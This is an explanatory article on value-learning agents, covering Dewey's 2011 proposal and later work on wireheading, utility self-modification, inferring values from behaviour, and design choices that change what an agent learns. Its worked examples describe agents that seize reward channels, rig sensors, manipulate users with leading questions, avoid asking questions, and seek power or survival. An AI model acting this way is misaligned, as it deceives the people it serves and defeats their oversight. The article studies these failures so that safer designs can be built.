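# Value learning agents: Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal and its successors

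## Dewey's proposal: learn the utility function instead of maximizing reward

In value learning, designers leave an artificial agent uncertain about what is worth achieving and give it a way to find out, instead of writing its goals in directly or rewarding it with a signal for good behaviour. Daniel Dewey set out the idea formally in *Learning What to Value* (2011), a short paper in the Springer proceedings of that year's conference on Artificial General Intelligence. Dewey started from I. J. Good's theory that very intelligent machines would go through repeated rounds of self-improvement. How well human values fared after that would depend on the machines' goals, so it matters what kind of goal designers can give them at the start. Later writers have argued over whether human behaviour reveals human values, whether a learning agent has reason to tamper with what it learns, and whether its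 uncertainty would make it defer to people.

### Agents, histories and evidence

The theory uses a simple model of an agent. At each time step, the agent takes an action and its environment returns an observation. The full sequence of actions and observations is the history. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess game played over a text interface, where the actions are typed moves and the observations describe the board. The agent also has beliefs, which assign a probability to each observation that could follow a given history and next action.

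A reward signal is a number in the agent's observation, such as 1 after a won game and 0 otherwise, meant to indicate how well the agent is doing. A reward maximizer's final goal is a high total reward. A utility function is any rule that assigns every possible history a number for how good it is. Adding up the rewards is one such rule, but a utility function can also depend on the positions on the board, or on what the agent did to reach them. Rewards reach the agent from outside, through some physical channel, whereas the agent computes utilities itself.

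Bayesian updating is the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence. The updated probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. For example, a household robot might assign a 60 percent probability to its user wanting tea and 40 percent to the user wanting coffee. It then sees the user fill the kettle, which a user who wants tea would do 80 percent of the time and one who wants coffee 40 percent. The overall probability of the user filling the kettle was 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the probability of tea rises to (0.6 × 0.8) / 0.64 = 0.75. If the user had not filled the kettle, the probability of tea would have fallen to one third.

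### The case against maximizing reward

Dewey starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward maximizer. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) presents AIXI as an optimal reinforcement learner for an unknown environment. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) notes, but it is useful for showing what reward maximization leads to when the agent makes no mistakes. Researchers still treat the theory as a limiting case. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "universal AI" at the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

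A designer can reward an agent whenever it does something people want. In Dewey's view, the agent's goal is still reward, and what people want matters to it only as a means. The arrangement works while the agent is weak, because pleasing people is the best way it can find to get reward. A more capable agent finds other ways, such as taking over the reward channel or manipulating whoever gives the rewards, and these can yield more reward than doing everything people want. Greater ability therefore gives the agent both more reason and more power to get reward without serving human goals, which is a bad property in a design meant for extremely capable machines.

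This outcome is usually called wireheading, which means taking control of the reward signal, or of other evidence, instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. Hibbard traces the word to laboratory rats of the 1950s that went without food to keep triggering a wire in the pleasure centres of their brains.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, presented at the same 2011 conference, Ring and Orseau worked out when a reward maximizer would switch from doing its task to controlling its own reward. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent with the box can give itself 1 at every step. If the agent earns an average reward of r without the box, it turns to the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). That threshold is two thirds for an average of 0.5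 and about 91 percent for an average of 0.9. A higher reward for the task therefore only raises the certainty required, and an agent can become more certain by exploring. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified version of that setting, the optimal reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive, because losing its code is the only thing that could still interrupt its reward.

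Hutter himself now shares the worry. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they gave it. These arguments apply to agents whose final goal is reward. Whether training by reward produces such agents is a separate empirical question.

### Three rules for choosing an action

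Dewey compares three kinds of agent, each of which scores the available actions and takes the one with the highest score. In the formulas below, a is the action being scored, "past" is the history so far, and h is a complete history ending at some last step m. P(h | past, a) is the probability the agent assigns to h given the past and action a, taking its own later choices into account. Σₕ is a sum over all possible complete histories.

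A reward maximizer uses this rule, where rₖ is the reward at the present step k and rₘ the reward at the last step:

score(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)

An agent with one fixed utility function U replaces the sum of rewards by the utility of the whole history:

score(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × U(h)

A value learner replaces the single U by an average over many candidates. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given the history h, and Σᵤ adds up over all the candidates:

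score(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

Dewey expects an agent with a fixed utility function U to behave quite differently from a reward maximizer, for example in whether it would rewrite its own goal. The agent scores every possible future by the U it has now. A future in which it has adopted an easier goal will usually score badly, because the agent will have stopped working for U. Everitt and colleagues later proved a version of this. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug in its interface that lets a typed command replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the program scores each later moment by the function it will hold at that moment, typing the command is optimal. If it scores by its present function and predicts that its altered self would play worse chess, it leaves the command alone. A program that uses its present function but overlooks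 the effect on its own later choices is indifferent to the change, and may damage itself by accident.

The proof does not cover a program that leaves its goal intact but tampers with the board display. Dewey's answer to sensor tampering is that U takes in the whole history, including the agent's own actions, so it can assign no value to pleasant observations that the agent produced by tampering. Whether it does so depends on how the designer writes U. Ring and Orseau also examined a goal-seeking agent whose utility depends only on its observations, and it uses the delusion box much as the reward maximizer does. Replying to both papers, Hibbard proposed that the agent should compute utility from its learned model of the world. In Hibbard's example, a dog owner who cares whether the dogs are happy consults a mental picture of them resting in the kitchen, and watching a film changes what the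 owner sees without changing that picture. Hibbard supports the proposal with two small worked examples but offers no general proof.

A more basic drawback of a fixed utility function is that somebody has to write it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give "make humans happy" as an example of a goal that is hard to specify. They add that the function has to operate on the agent's internal representation of the world, which the designers may not understand if the agent is a neural network.

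The value learner has an advantage here because its designer does not need to know U. The designer instead supplies a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule, P(U | h), that sets how probable each candidate is after any history. Experience can improve the agent's forecast, P(h | past, a), but nothing the agent observes can correct P(U | h), because the designer has already specified what each history would show about U.

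A simpler agent that holds a best guess at U and replaces it as evidence comes in would have a reason to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent foresees the replacement and judges it by its present utility function, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The value learner avoids this conflict because its score already accounts for what it may learn about U.

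### Tea or coffee

Before anyone has touched the kettle, the household robot has two candidate utility functions. One, with probability 0.6, assigns 1 to serving tea and 0 to serving coffee. The other, with probability 0.4, reverses these values. The robot can serve a drink immediately or first ask the user, who will answer truthfully. Asking lowers utility by 0.1 because the interruption annoys the user.

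| Action | Worth if the user wants tea | Worth if the user wants coffee | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve tea at once | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Serve coffee at once | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then serve the drink named | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The value learner asks. It would do so whenever asking reduced utility by less than 0.4, but if it were already 95 percent sure that the user wanted tea, it would serve tea without asking, since that would have an expected utility of 0.95. It asks because the answer can change which drink it serves, not because anyone programmed it to be curious or polite. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) traces the general result to Good, who showed in 1967 that, under broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower expected utility. The paper treats uncertainty about one's *own* values as a different case that needs its own theorem. Good's theorem covers Dewey's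 robot because the robot treats the user's wish as a fact about the world.

The result depends on the robot weighing the candidates by P(U | h), the probabilities it will have after hearing the answer. If it used its present 60/40 mix instead, it would still rate tea at 0.6 and coffee at 0.4 after hearing "coffee", so any answer would be useless to it. Asking would score only 0.5, and the robot would serve tea without asking. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay on Dewey's formula, makes the same point with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and does not know whether the customer is at home or at work.

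The essay explains that scoring by later probabilities does not repeat the error of the chess program that judged the future by whatever function it would then hold. P(U | h) is an abstract rule that maps histories to probabilities, not a physical register in the machine. If the robot overwrites its memory so that it "believes" in some easy goal, the overwriting becomes part of the history from which the rule assigns probabilities.

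A reward maximizer in the same kitchen receives a signal of 1 whenever the user is satisfied with the drink, and it faces the same penalty for asking. If it has no other way to get reward, it also asks, and an onlooker could not tell the two robots apart. If it can set the signal itself for a penalty below 0.1, it does that instead, and the user gets no drink.

### What Dewey left open

The part of the value-learning formula in square brackets takes a history and returns a number, so it is itself a utility function, as *Value learners & wireheading* observes. A value learner is therefore still an agent with one fixed utility function, which the designer has written as a pool of candidates and a rule for weighing them by the evidence. Like any such agent, it has a reason to leave its goal alone, but it also has a reason to tamper with the evidence if its utility function happens to favour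 histories in which it has done so.

Dewey addresses that exposure only in a footnote, which claims that an agent cannot purposefully change the probability of any utility function as long as the probabilities obey the usual axioms. The kettle example shows why this is plausible. Before looking, the robot expects to end at 0.75 with probability 0.64 and at one third with probability 0.36. These average to the 0.6 it started with, so it cannot push the probability of tea in a chosen direction by looking. But the footnote's claim does not hold for every rule of evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) uses a formula of the same form to value a learning process, and describes an agent that gives up reward with certainty.

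*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* was early to cite Dewey, both for the claim that reward maximizers may wirehead and for the alternative of a utility function over states of affairs. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much wider public, discussing value learning as one way to load human values into a machine. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, illustrates the idea with an owner who calls certain actions "friendly". A reward learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, while a value learner would treat it as a clue to something else. The value learner would gain nothing by tricking the owner into saying the word, because the trick would make it a worse clue.

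Whether a real system would treat the word as a clue depends on two things that Dewey's paper leaves to the designer. The first is the pool of candidate utility functions. In the discussion under the guide, one reader asks why anyone should expect to produce a pool that contains an adequate one. If the user in the kitchen wants water, no answer will get the robot to serve it, because evidence can only shift probability among the candidates already in the pool. The candidates also need a common scale. If the coffee function assigns 2 instead of 1 to the right drink, a robot that cannot ask will serve coffee, with an expected utility of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, even though tea is still more likely to be the right drink by its own estimate.

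The rule of evidence is harder still to specify. Dewey's abstract says that agents can learn any utility function provided that people give them an idea of "what constitutes evidence about that utility function", and the claim depends heavily on that condition. The robot's question worked only because its rule already treated the spoken answer as decisive. Another reader of the guide objects that a machine trained on such signals cannot tell "do what earns the label" from "seize the labelling button", since both fit the training data. The reply is that a learner that treats the label as an *effect* of an action being good has no reason to seize the button. This soundly describes the P(U | h) one would want, but does not explain how to build it. Five years after Dewey's proposal, Everitt and Hutter compared designs and entered "depends" for value learning under both ease of control and avoidance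 of wireheading. They listed the probability of each utility function given the observations as something the designer still has to specify.

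## Whether human values can be learned from evidence, and how much of them is needed

In 2015 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the problems a designer would have to solve to supply the rule of evidence that Dewey had left unspecified. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah questioned how much a machine needs to learn about human values.

### Learning from labelled outcomes

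In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argues that human values are too complex to write down. One example is Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple system to recognize happy faces and voices, then have a powerful machine bring about as many of them as it can. The best plan by that standard is to manufacture vast numbers of cheap dolls that set off the recognizer, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Forbidding dolls would not help much, because the machine would turn to the next best plan, such as stimulating people's pleasure centres. If a goal omits something people care about, the machine has no reason to protect it and will sacrifice it for a little more of whatever the goal includes.

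Soares considers teaching a machine human values from labelled examples, the way engineers train a system to spot cats in a video. Nobody can write down a rule for either. People would label outcomes as good or bad, and the machine would generalize from the labels to the outcomes it could bring about. Soares finds three problems with this approach.

A machine might remove its own learning mechanism, much as the simple agent protects its best guess at U from being replaced. If the machine currently rates worlds full of smiling dolls highest, and can foresee that more labels would lower those ratings, it has a reason to disable that mechanism.

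The labels can also lose their meaning when the machine's picture of the world changes. Soares imagines programmers who want a machine to make diamond. They think in terms of atoms, so they label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms and write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's world model. The machine then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. The tool finds no carbon, so every outcome in the new model scores the same. The machine's behavior then depends on the tiny probability it still gives to a world where carbon atoms are fundamental. It needs a way to work out that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by carbon.

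The third problem is that the labels may leave out a dimension that matters. Soares retells a machine-learning parable about a system trained to detect tanks hidden among trees. It failed on new pictures because it had learned to detect brightness: all the tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and all the empty ones on a sunny day. Labels that rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly could likewise teach a machine to value anything that looks happy, since few people would think to include a smiling doll labelled "worthless". A safe learner would have to notice such gaps and ask about the important ones first. For example, it would have to ask whether a happy-looking thing needs a brain to be valuable before asking about wind patterns or elevation.

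Soares also considers having the machine infer what its operators want, since a machine with a good model of people might already be able to answer that last question. He gives no complete method, and he warns against relying on what the operators can see. For example, an operator who wants a friend taken into hiding may be satisfied by a false report that the friend is safe.

### Ambitious and narrow learning

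In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes a spectrum. At the ambitious end, an agent learns what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if that person died tomorrow. At the narrow end, it learns the goals a person is pursuing now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Ambitious learning must settle questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against others', and extend the answers to technologies and kinds of creature that do not exist yet. Christiano doubts that there is always a single fact about "what I want" in such cases.

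The obvious objection to narrow learning is that people will eventually want machines to make far better plans than they can. Christiano replies that some of the goals people already pursue are very general, such as "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy", gaining resources, and finding out what they want. A machine could use its full abilities to pursue these goals and leave people in control of the results. It would need a robust concept of "control", but it would not need to settle cases where human intuitions conflict, and it could keep consulting its users as circumstances changed. A narrow learner could also help people deliberate by pointing out errors they would recognize as such, and the outcome of that deliberation could later serve as a definition of value. Christiano presents this as a reason to stop dismissing narrow learning, but admits that its relation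 to controlling superintelligent systems is poorly understood.

Shah's online sequence *Value Learning* (2018–19) is less hopeful about ambitious learning. Its opening essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines the aim as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, so that a machine optimizing it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the power to put a person in any simulated situation with false memories and watch what happens. Even then, to do better than people, the machine must know which of their actions are mistakes. It cannot learn this from the data alone, so the designer has to assume a model of human error, and if that model is wrong, the machine will learn the wrong values. Shah concludes that ambitious learning is "probably not what we should be aiming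 for" and prefers systems that people keep correcting.

Christiano and Shah both recommend looking at narrow learning, but they define it differently. Christiano's narrow learner learns a person's immediate goals and instrumental values. Shah calls learning narrow when it produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain, whether or not the machine infers any goals. A robot that copies the movements its owner makes when using a kettle is a narrow learner by Shah's definition, but it has not clearly learned a goal of the kind Christiano describes. Shah regards the two definitions as different ways of describing the same idea.

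### Why behaviour does not determine values

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, looks for a reward function that an agent's observed actions would serve. Several reward functions usually fit, but much of this ambiguity is manageable. Doubling every reward does not change which actions are best, and observing a perfectly rational agent in more environments narrows down the remaining possibilities. The main difficulty in applying the method to people is that they are not perfectly rational.

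Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p is the process, with all its biases, that turns R into behaviour. The person's behaviour π, meaning what they would do in every situation, is then

π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the human's policy π completely, so it could learn nothing from further observation. It still has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. Any R fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

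Suppose the user of the household robot makes tea every morning and, because someone has mislabelled the jars, puts salt in it. A sensible observer concludes that the user wants sugar and is mistaken about the jar. These three pairs fit the behaviour equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces this behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
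| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Wants salt in the tea and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes everything they do and always chooses the worst action |

A robot that accepted the first pair would have no reason to do anything for the user. The second pair would lead it to add salt, and the third would lead it to do anything except what the user does.

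Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but that preference doesn't rule out these three pairs, which are very simple even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits gives π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The pairs in the table need only π and a few extra instructions, which puts them close to the minimum. The sensible pair also has to record how biased people are in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires a good deal of information beyond π, though they offer this step as a conjecture. The result also depends on a reasonable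 choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair was the shortest.

Even if the conjecture is wrong, favouring simpler explanations of a person's behaviour cannot distinguish their values from the exact opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner seek low reward instead of high leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program almost no longer.

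Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a machine could do if it acted without resolving this ambiguity. Regret is the reward that the best possible behaviour would have earned minus the reward the machine actually earns. Using an earlier theorem of Everitt and others, they show that whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. For example, suppose a robot must choose between serving tea and coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The largest possible regret is then 2. A robot that always serves tea risks the full 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever drink is right, which is the lowest it can guarantee. The bound doesn't predict how a real system would perform, because it describes the worst case among all possible reward functions, but observation alone cannot rule that case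 out.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

People infer each other's wishes and often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong, and call these "normative assumptions". An agent cannot learn these assumptions by observing behaviour, but a designer could try to build in a small set of them and have the agent learn the rest from data. It is unclear how far people share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper cites studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

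Much inverse reinforcement learning already assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often than worse ones and make errors at random. This assumption works badly when errors are systematic. If a user picks up the salt by mistake every morning, a learner that expects only random errors will conclude that the user likes salt. A reader of Shah's essay suggested assuming instead that people may be wrong about anything except how they would like to live while they work out what they value. Shah thought this was better than most models of error but might still be wrong, since people may say they want to be free of a machine's influence when they would be better off listening to it.

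*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an observer can learn, under two different assumptions, about a person who is still learning what they like, such as someone trying out film genres. The observer sees the person's choices but not how much they enjoyed them. If the observer assumes only that the person's choices become, on average, nearly as good as the best available, it can learn which option is best by predicting that the person will repeat their last choice, but it cannot learn how the other options compare. Someone who always drinks tea might like coffee just as much or might hate it, and a robot would need to know which when the tea runs out.

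The observer can learn much more if the person is Boltzmann-rational and their own estimates of what they like become accurate over time. How often the person picks a worse drink then shows how much worse it is. A person who picks tea three times as often as coffee values it more by ln 3 ≈ 1.1, divided by a number that measures how consistently they pick the better option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks with time if every option gets tried and the observer knows that number. They leave open whether similar guarantees hold for some other measures of error, and note that real people are not Boltzmann-rational.

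Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) starts from a different gap in the evidence. Even a perfect reading of someone's behaviour would not cover everything they care about. De Font-Reaulx has never had occasion to show a dislike of scorpions in the bedroom, yet anyone can guess it, because a scorpion threatens health and other things that people value. The paper proposes inferring values from other values. An outcome's value is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose a woman rates having flu at −10 and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 30 to 10 percent. Her expected loss falls from 3 to 1, so a machine can infer that vaccination is worth 2 to her even if she has never mentioned it.

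This would help with Soares's missing dimensions, and it explains how people can predict each other's attitudes to disasters that have never happened. The machine would still need normative assumptions, because it has to learn the first values from somewhere and must assume that people reason sensibly from one value to the next. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a person's reasoning rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless.

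### How much error a learner can afford

A learner that ignores the link between means and ends can make serious mistakes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

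They then construct a small world with three states. An agent waits in a common state worth 0 until, with a small probability at each step, it reaches an intermediate state worth −1. It can stay there or move on to a goal state worth a large amount, and from the goal it returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 percent per step. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps waiting for each visit to the goal, and averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because people were pleased to see the agent get that far. By the learned function, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while always moving on earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays and gets −1 per step by the true function, which is the worst possible result.

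Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state world any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. They also show how the confusion can arise. Researchers often train a reward model by asking people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer, assuming that people judge only what happens within each stretch. If people also consider where each stretch is heading, the model can treat their hopes for the future as rewards. The proof of this result assumes unlimited data and comparisons of single steps. The theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching the key.

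The result points to a risk in Christiano's proposal, because staying in control of AI systems is largely a means to other things. A machine that treated human control as an end in itself might protect it but never do anything useful with it. Christiano's machine would keep asking its users questions, so they might notice the problem, but only if they could tell that the machine had stopped making progress.

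*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks how accurate a learned value function must be before it is safe to give to an extremely powerful optimizer. In the paper's railway example, an agent controls two switches, which gives four possible outcomes. People rate three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees exactly on the first three but rates the crash at 1 will cause a crash once it is powerful enough. More generally, if a world has finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a test that tolerates an error about even one state can let through a value function that leads to the worst outcome.

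This result shows what could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce such a function. It also assumes unlimited optimization. Cross and colleagues themselves recommend limiting how hard a system optimizes, for example by having it pick at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. That fits Shah's view that a perfect utility function is the wrong target.

### Do language models already know what people value?

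In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of Soares's problem much easier. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* distinguishes a machine that understands human values, but might lie about them or stay silent, from an explicit function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would say which outcomes were good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person, and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had once expected such a function to be hard to obtain, and should now think alignment somewhat easier than they had, but did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. The evidence was everyday experience with the model, not a controlled test on unfamiliar outcomes.

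Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that since 1996 he had never expected superintelligent machines to have trouble modelling reality accurately. On this view, the hard part is making a machine care about human values. A machine can correct its false beliefs when they lead to failed predictions, but a preference for the wrong thing produces no such errors to learn from. Soares made a similar point about caring, and also doubted that human-level moral judgement would be good enough to rely on. The theorem of Cross and colleagues gives that doubt some support, at least for a machine that optimizes without limit. Barnett thought it unreasonable to require better than human-level judgement, and inconsistent with MIRI's earlier essays. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, granted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have such good language skills so early.

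Soares's 2015 paper supports both sides. It states that a machine able to understand human intentions must also "be purposefully constructed to pursue them", and compares a machine that only understands them to people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and go on using contraceptives. So MIRI's researchers did not invent the distinction between understanding and pursuing intentions after the fact. But the paper also calls extracting preferences from a model of a human "no easy task", and much of it concerns how to get a usable rating of outcomes. Barnett has the better case on that part. Language models learn from text in which people explain their reasons and call each other's actions mistakes, which gives the models much of what Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour alone. We still have to assume that those explanations are reliable, but this is more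 plausible than assuming that people never make systematic errors.

The disagreement has since moved to what drives the models' own behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training produces strange drives that happen to earn high reward, and that these would lead to disaster in a much more powerful system. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but finds it less worrying than they do, especially for systems of intermediate ability that could help with safety research. One reason for hope is that the comparison between training and evolution is imperfect. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a goal, whereas a language model learns human concepts of good and bad before anyone trains it to act on them. It is hard to tell by asking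 a model whether training has turned those concepts into its goals, because a model that understood human values without sharing them could give the same answers.

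## Whether a value learner will steer what it learns

A value learner scores its actions by what it expects to believe later about the right utility function. If it could choose those later beliefs, it would have a reason to choose ones that favor easily satisfied utility functions. In a footnote to *Learning What to Value*, Dewey denied that it could choose them, but he is right only under two conditions that his formula does not guarantee.

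### When Dewey's footnote holds

The footnote holds if the forecast P(h | a), where a is now a whole plan of action, and the rule of evidence P(U | h) both come from a single joint prior over histories and utility functions, and if the agent's actions have no effect on which utility function is the right one. Bayes' rule then gives

P(U | h) = P(U) × P(h | U, a) / P(h | a)

To find the probability that the agent expects to end up with, multiply both sides by P(h | a) and add up over all histories. The probabilities P(h | U, a) sum to 1, which leaves

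Σₕ P(h | a) × P(U | h) = P(U)

The plan a does not appear on the right, so no plan can raise or lower the expected probability of U.

In Dewey's design, however, the designer writes P(U | h) separately from the forecast, so the two can be inconsistent. Suppose the household robot treats the user's spoken answer as decisive, but has noticed that if it asks "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?", the user says yes 90 percent of the time, whichever drink they want. After any history, the robot's probabilities for tea and coffee add up to 1, as the axioms of probability require. But asking the leading question raises the expected probability of tea from 0.6 to 0.9, so if tea is easier to make, the robot has a reason to ask it. A robot with a joint prior would know that a user who wanted coffee was just as likely to say yes, so its probability for tea would stay at 0.6.

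### Cake or death

The same flaw can give an agent a reason to avoid asking a question. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that gives probability 0.5 to a utility function that counts cakes baked for people and 0.5 to one that counts people killed. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask first which is right, and it will fully accept the answer.

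Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, kill three people and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The second score is higher, so the agent doesn't ask.

This agent weighs each future by the probabilities it would hold in that future, as Dewey's formula requires. Its mistake is that it knows what it would learn but has not updated its beliefs to match. If an agent with a joint prior were certain it would hear "cake", and hearing it would make the agent certain that cake is what it should value, it would already value only cake. If the choice were between three cakes and one death, Armstrong's agent would score 3 by asking and 1.5 by not asking, so it would give up a good deal of utility to hear an answer it already expects.

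Armstrong's remedy is a condition called "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and every action a, the probability the agent expects to assign to u after taking a must equal the probability it assigns to u now. The agent can still learn, as long as its possible later probabilities average out to its present one, as they did for the robot watching the kettle.

An agent can meet this condition and still steer what it learns. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, where the two things are cake and death, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. If it doesn't ask which goal is right, it expects to score 1.5 by making the easy one. It also foresees that a reliable source, if asked, will say that the right goal is the hard one. It would then make one of the hard thing and score only 1, so it prefers not to ask. Cake and death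 are equally likely to be the hard one, so the expected probability that each is the right goal stays at 0.5 and the agent meets the condition. Armstrong therefore requires the expected probability to stay the same given any fact, such as "cakes are easy to make".

Armstrong admits it is unclear how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, and that the condition may be too strict to be useful. He instead describes an agent that receives exact compensation for every change of utility function, so that it neither seeks nor resists one. Its flaw is that it would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

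### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter offered a more concrete design, "value reinforcement learning", in which the agent treats reward as evidence about the utility function. A person who knows the true utility function looks at the state of the world, s, and sends its utility as a reward. The agent receives a reward r, which is the same number unless the agent has tampered with its sensor. It then discards every candidate utility function that assigns s any number other than r. The value of an action is

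V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × [ Σᵤ P(u | s, r) × u(s) ]

where the outer sum runs over all states and rewards. Every candidate that survives assigns r to s, so the part in brackets always equals r, and V(a) is simply the expected reward. Without some further restriction, this value learner behaves exactly like a reward maximizer and has the same reason to wirehead.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can steer the game to a neutral position or to a loss, and can make its sensor report any reward it likes. It has two candidates:

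| Candidate | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, the true one | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the program loses on purpose and makes the sensor report 1, it has to discard u₁, which predicted a sensor reading of −1 for a loss. That leaves u₂, under which a lost game is worth 1. Playing honestly for the neutral position is worth 0, so the program loses on purpose and fakes the reward for a win.

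The remedy compares the program's ordinary prediction of the reward its sensor will show with the reward that its candidates imply it should show. Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving if these two forecasts agree in every state the action could lead to, and they allow the program only such actions. For a lost game, the candidates imply a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. A rigged sensor would show 1 for certain, so the forecasts would disagree and the program may not rig it. Losing with an unrigged sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than 0, so the program tries not to lose.

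Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the permitted actions, an action's value depends only on the states it leads to and on the agent's current probabilities for the candidates. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the evidence, although it still learns from the rewards it receives. Nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering, because checking the agent's own forecasts is enough. Some tampering passes the check. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 agrees with both candidates in a neutral position, but the agent gains nothing from it.

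They also tried the design in a toy world with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four kinds of sensor. One sensor was honest, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always showed −3 and one always showed 3, the maximum. The agents could go directly to any state. A reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The restricted agent kept to permitted states, which under most settings all had honest sensors. The experiment confirms that the calculation works in a world small enough to write out in full, but not that the method would work in a large learning system.

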